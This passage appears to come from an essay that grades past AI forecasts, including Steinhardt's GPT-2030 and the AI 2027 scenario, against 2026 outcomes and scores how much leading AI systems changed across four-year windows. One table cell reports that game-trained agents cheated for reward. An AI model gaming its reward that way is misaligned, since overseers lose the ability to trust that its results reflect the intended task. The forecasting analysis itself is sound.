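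He described the kind of AI system that would exist better than its abilities. He expected the age of the AI assistant to have arrived by 2026, and it has. But he gave little hint of AI that writes most of a company's code or helps solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. He also gave far more weight to AI-driven propaganda and censorship than events have justified so far, and he expected the largest models to stop growing for a time in the middle of the decade.

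### Steinhardt's GPT-2030

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be much too low. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt hired professional forecasters to predict the best AI score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%.

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) extended trends in compute, speed and performance to describe a language model at the end of the decade. It predicted that the model would probably be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, and that its developer could run enough copies to do about 1.8 million years of human work. The copies could also pool what they learned, and together might gain 2,500 years of experience in a day.

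Nobody can fully judge this forecast until 2030. Its predictions about mathematics and hacking look accurate so far, or even too conservative. Large groups of copies are also already in use, including the thousand agents that built an operating system for Anthropic, but pooled learning has not arrived. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models repeatedly play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*, and reported little evidence that they learn from experience. Steinhardt's estimate of what pooled learning would provide may still be reasonable, but it depends on an ability that leading models have never had.

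### AI 2027 and its graders

Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Alexander, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario begins with clumsy AI agents in 2025. AI then takes over more and more of the programming at a leading laboratory, whose research accelerates until superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027.

Early in 2026, the forecasters who wrote the scenario graded their own predictions for 2025. They concluded that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario places 32 months after publication would take about 49 months, so they would happen in the spring of 2029 instead of at the end of 2027.

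A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench, a programming test. It predicted that the record would rise from about 64% to 85% by the end of August 2025, but the record reached about 75%, roughly half the predicted gain. Another commenter thought GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success was strong evidence against the scenario's fastest curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right that no model would reach four hours in 2025, but according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview did so in early 2026, only a few months late.

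Naam still judges the original scenario harshly, because he finds that it overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can finish alone by more than 100 times. thezvi considers reality several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. They disagree this much because Naam measures how long a job AI can finish alone, while thezvi measures how much faster a company improves its models. AI can speed up research as an assistant well before it can do any of the jobs unaided.

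The scenario's most important predictions about what kind of system transformative AI will be aren't due yet. It has models learning continuously from January 2027 and reasoning in strings of numbers from about March. GPT-6 Astra's reported looping is a small step towards reasoning in numbers. If both changes happen on time, transformative AI would be very different from the models that most safety researchers have studied, and the scenario would have predicted this two years in advance.

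| Forecast | Capability | Method | Behaviour | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game-trained agents, about 2016–18 | Partly right: superhuman play, but no general ability from games | Wrong by 2020, partly right by 2026 | Right about cheating for reward, wrong about language | Wrong for chatbots, right about using computers |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Too low by 2026 | Mostly right | Mostly right | Right about assistants, too much propaganda |
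| Steinhardt, 2023, for 2030 | On course or too slow | Right so far | Pooled learning has not appeared | Right so far about many copies |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Too fast on most measures, too slow on one | Right so far, main changes due in 2027 | Mostly right so far | Mostly right so far |

Only the row for *AI 2027* draws on the forecasters' own grading. The other marks are judgements made in hindsight, and a reader who gave more weight to Kokotajlo's predictions about propaganda than to those about programming would mark him lower. Capability forecasts have sometimes overestimated progress and sometimes underestimated it, so there is no simple way to correct the next one.

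### Four-year windows since 2012

The table more systematically tests the prediction that leading AI systems will have the same character a few years later. It compares AlexNet in 2012 with AlphaGo in 2016, AlphaGo with GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-3 with o1 in 2024, and ChatGPT in 2022 with Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026, all as of the end of the year. "Yes" means the prediction would have been right.

| Property | 2012–16 | 2016–20 | 2020–24 | 2022–26 |
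| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How developers train it | Partly: still deep networks, but with self-play | No: predicting text replaced playing games | Partly: same pretraining, with feedback and reinforcement learning added | Yes: same stages, in different proportions |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Yes: neither wrote any | Yes: neither did so by default | No: o1 reasons at length in words | Partly: ChatGPT did so when asked, Fable always does |
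| Where it is strong and weak | Partly: still good with patterns, but now also at planning | No: from one game to general language | Partly: still fluent, but much better at mathematics | Partly: still uneven, but mathematics became a strength |
| Whether it learns after release | Yes: it doesn't | Yes: it doesn't | Yes: it doesn't | Yes: it doesn't |
| What it costs, and who can pay | No: from two graphics cards to a large company | Yes: still a large company | Partly: same few companies, over 100 times the compute | Partly: same few companies, at much higher cost |
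| How people use it | Yes: one system for one task | No: one model for many tasks | No: from a developers' tool to a public assistant | Partly: assistants remain, with groups of agents added |
| Score out of 6, counting "partly" as half | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

The observer scores 13.5 out of 24, or 56%. Without the row on learning after release, which never changes, the score is 9.5 out of 20. Two of the other successes are also not very informative, because AlexNet and AlphaGo had no written reasoning to read. Predicting no change is therefore right about half the time over four years, and the window for transformative AI by the end of 2031 would be slightly longer.

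The most recent window has one of the best scores and is the only one with a plain "yes" for training method. This might mean that the field has settled down. But ChatGPT and Fable 5.2 are also the systems that people in 2026 know best, so continuity between them is easy to see. In ten years, the move from a chatbot to a group of agents trained mostly by reinforcement learning might look like a change of method.

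### How much the definitions decide

Most of these marks depend on how narrowly one defines "the same". In the training row, for example, the observer is right in all four windows if any large neural network that learns by small adjustments to its parameters counts as the same method, but wrong in all four if the network's design and every main stage of training have to match. Both definitions are reasonable, and the first is close to what Christiano meant by "prosaic".

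The record also contains only three separate windows, because the last two overlap. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from so few cases, adds one to the number of changes and two to the number of windows. With one change of method in three windows, the chance of a change in the next is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. Under the broadest definition there were no changes, and the chance is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Under the narrowest there were three, and the chance is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the definition.

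Hindsight also affects the choice of systems. The table uses AlphaGo for 2016 because it was the most celebrated AI of that year. Google also launched a new translation system in 2016, built from recurrent networks with attention and trained to predict a translation one piece at a time. An observer who had picked that system would have seen GPT-3 as the same basic idea with a better network and far more text, and the table's "no" for training would become "partly". In 2016 there was no obvious reason to prefer the translator as a guide to the future. Someone choosing a representative system in 2026 has the same problem, and the best guide to 2031 may be a product few people are paying attention to.

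The forecasts have been selected in a similar way. People still discuss Kokotajlo's 2021 essay because so much of it came true, while equally detailed predictions that failed are hard to find. He also helped write *AI 2027*, so the four forecasts aren't all independent. Sarma and colleagues complain that too few forecasts have resolved to judge how much to trust anyone's predictions. Forecasts about what kind of AI will arrive are even rarer than forecasts about when it will arrive.

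The three written forecasts also share the advantage that they were all written after GPT-3, when forecasters could assume that large transformers trained on text would remain central, and so far they have. Only the expectation about game-playing agents predated a change as large as the rise of transformers, and it got the method wrong.
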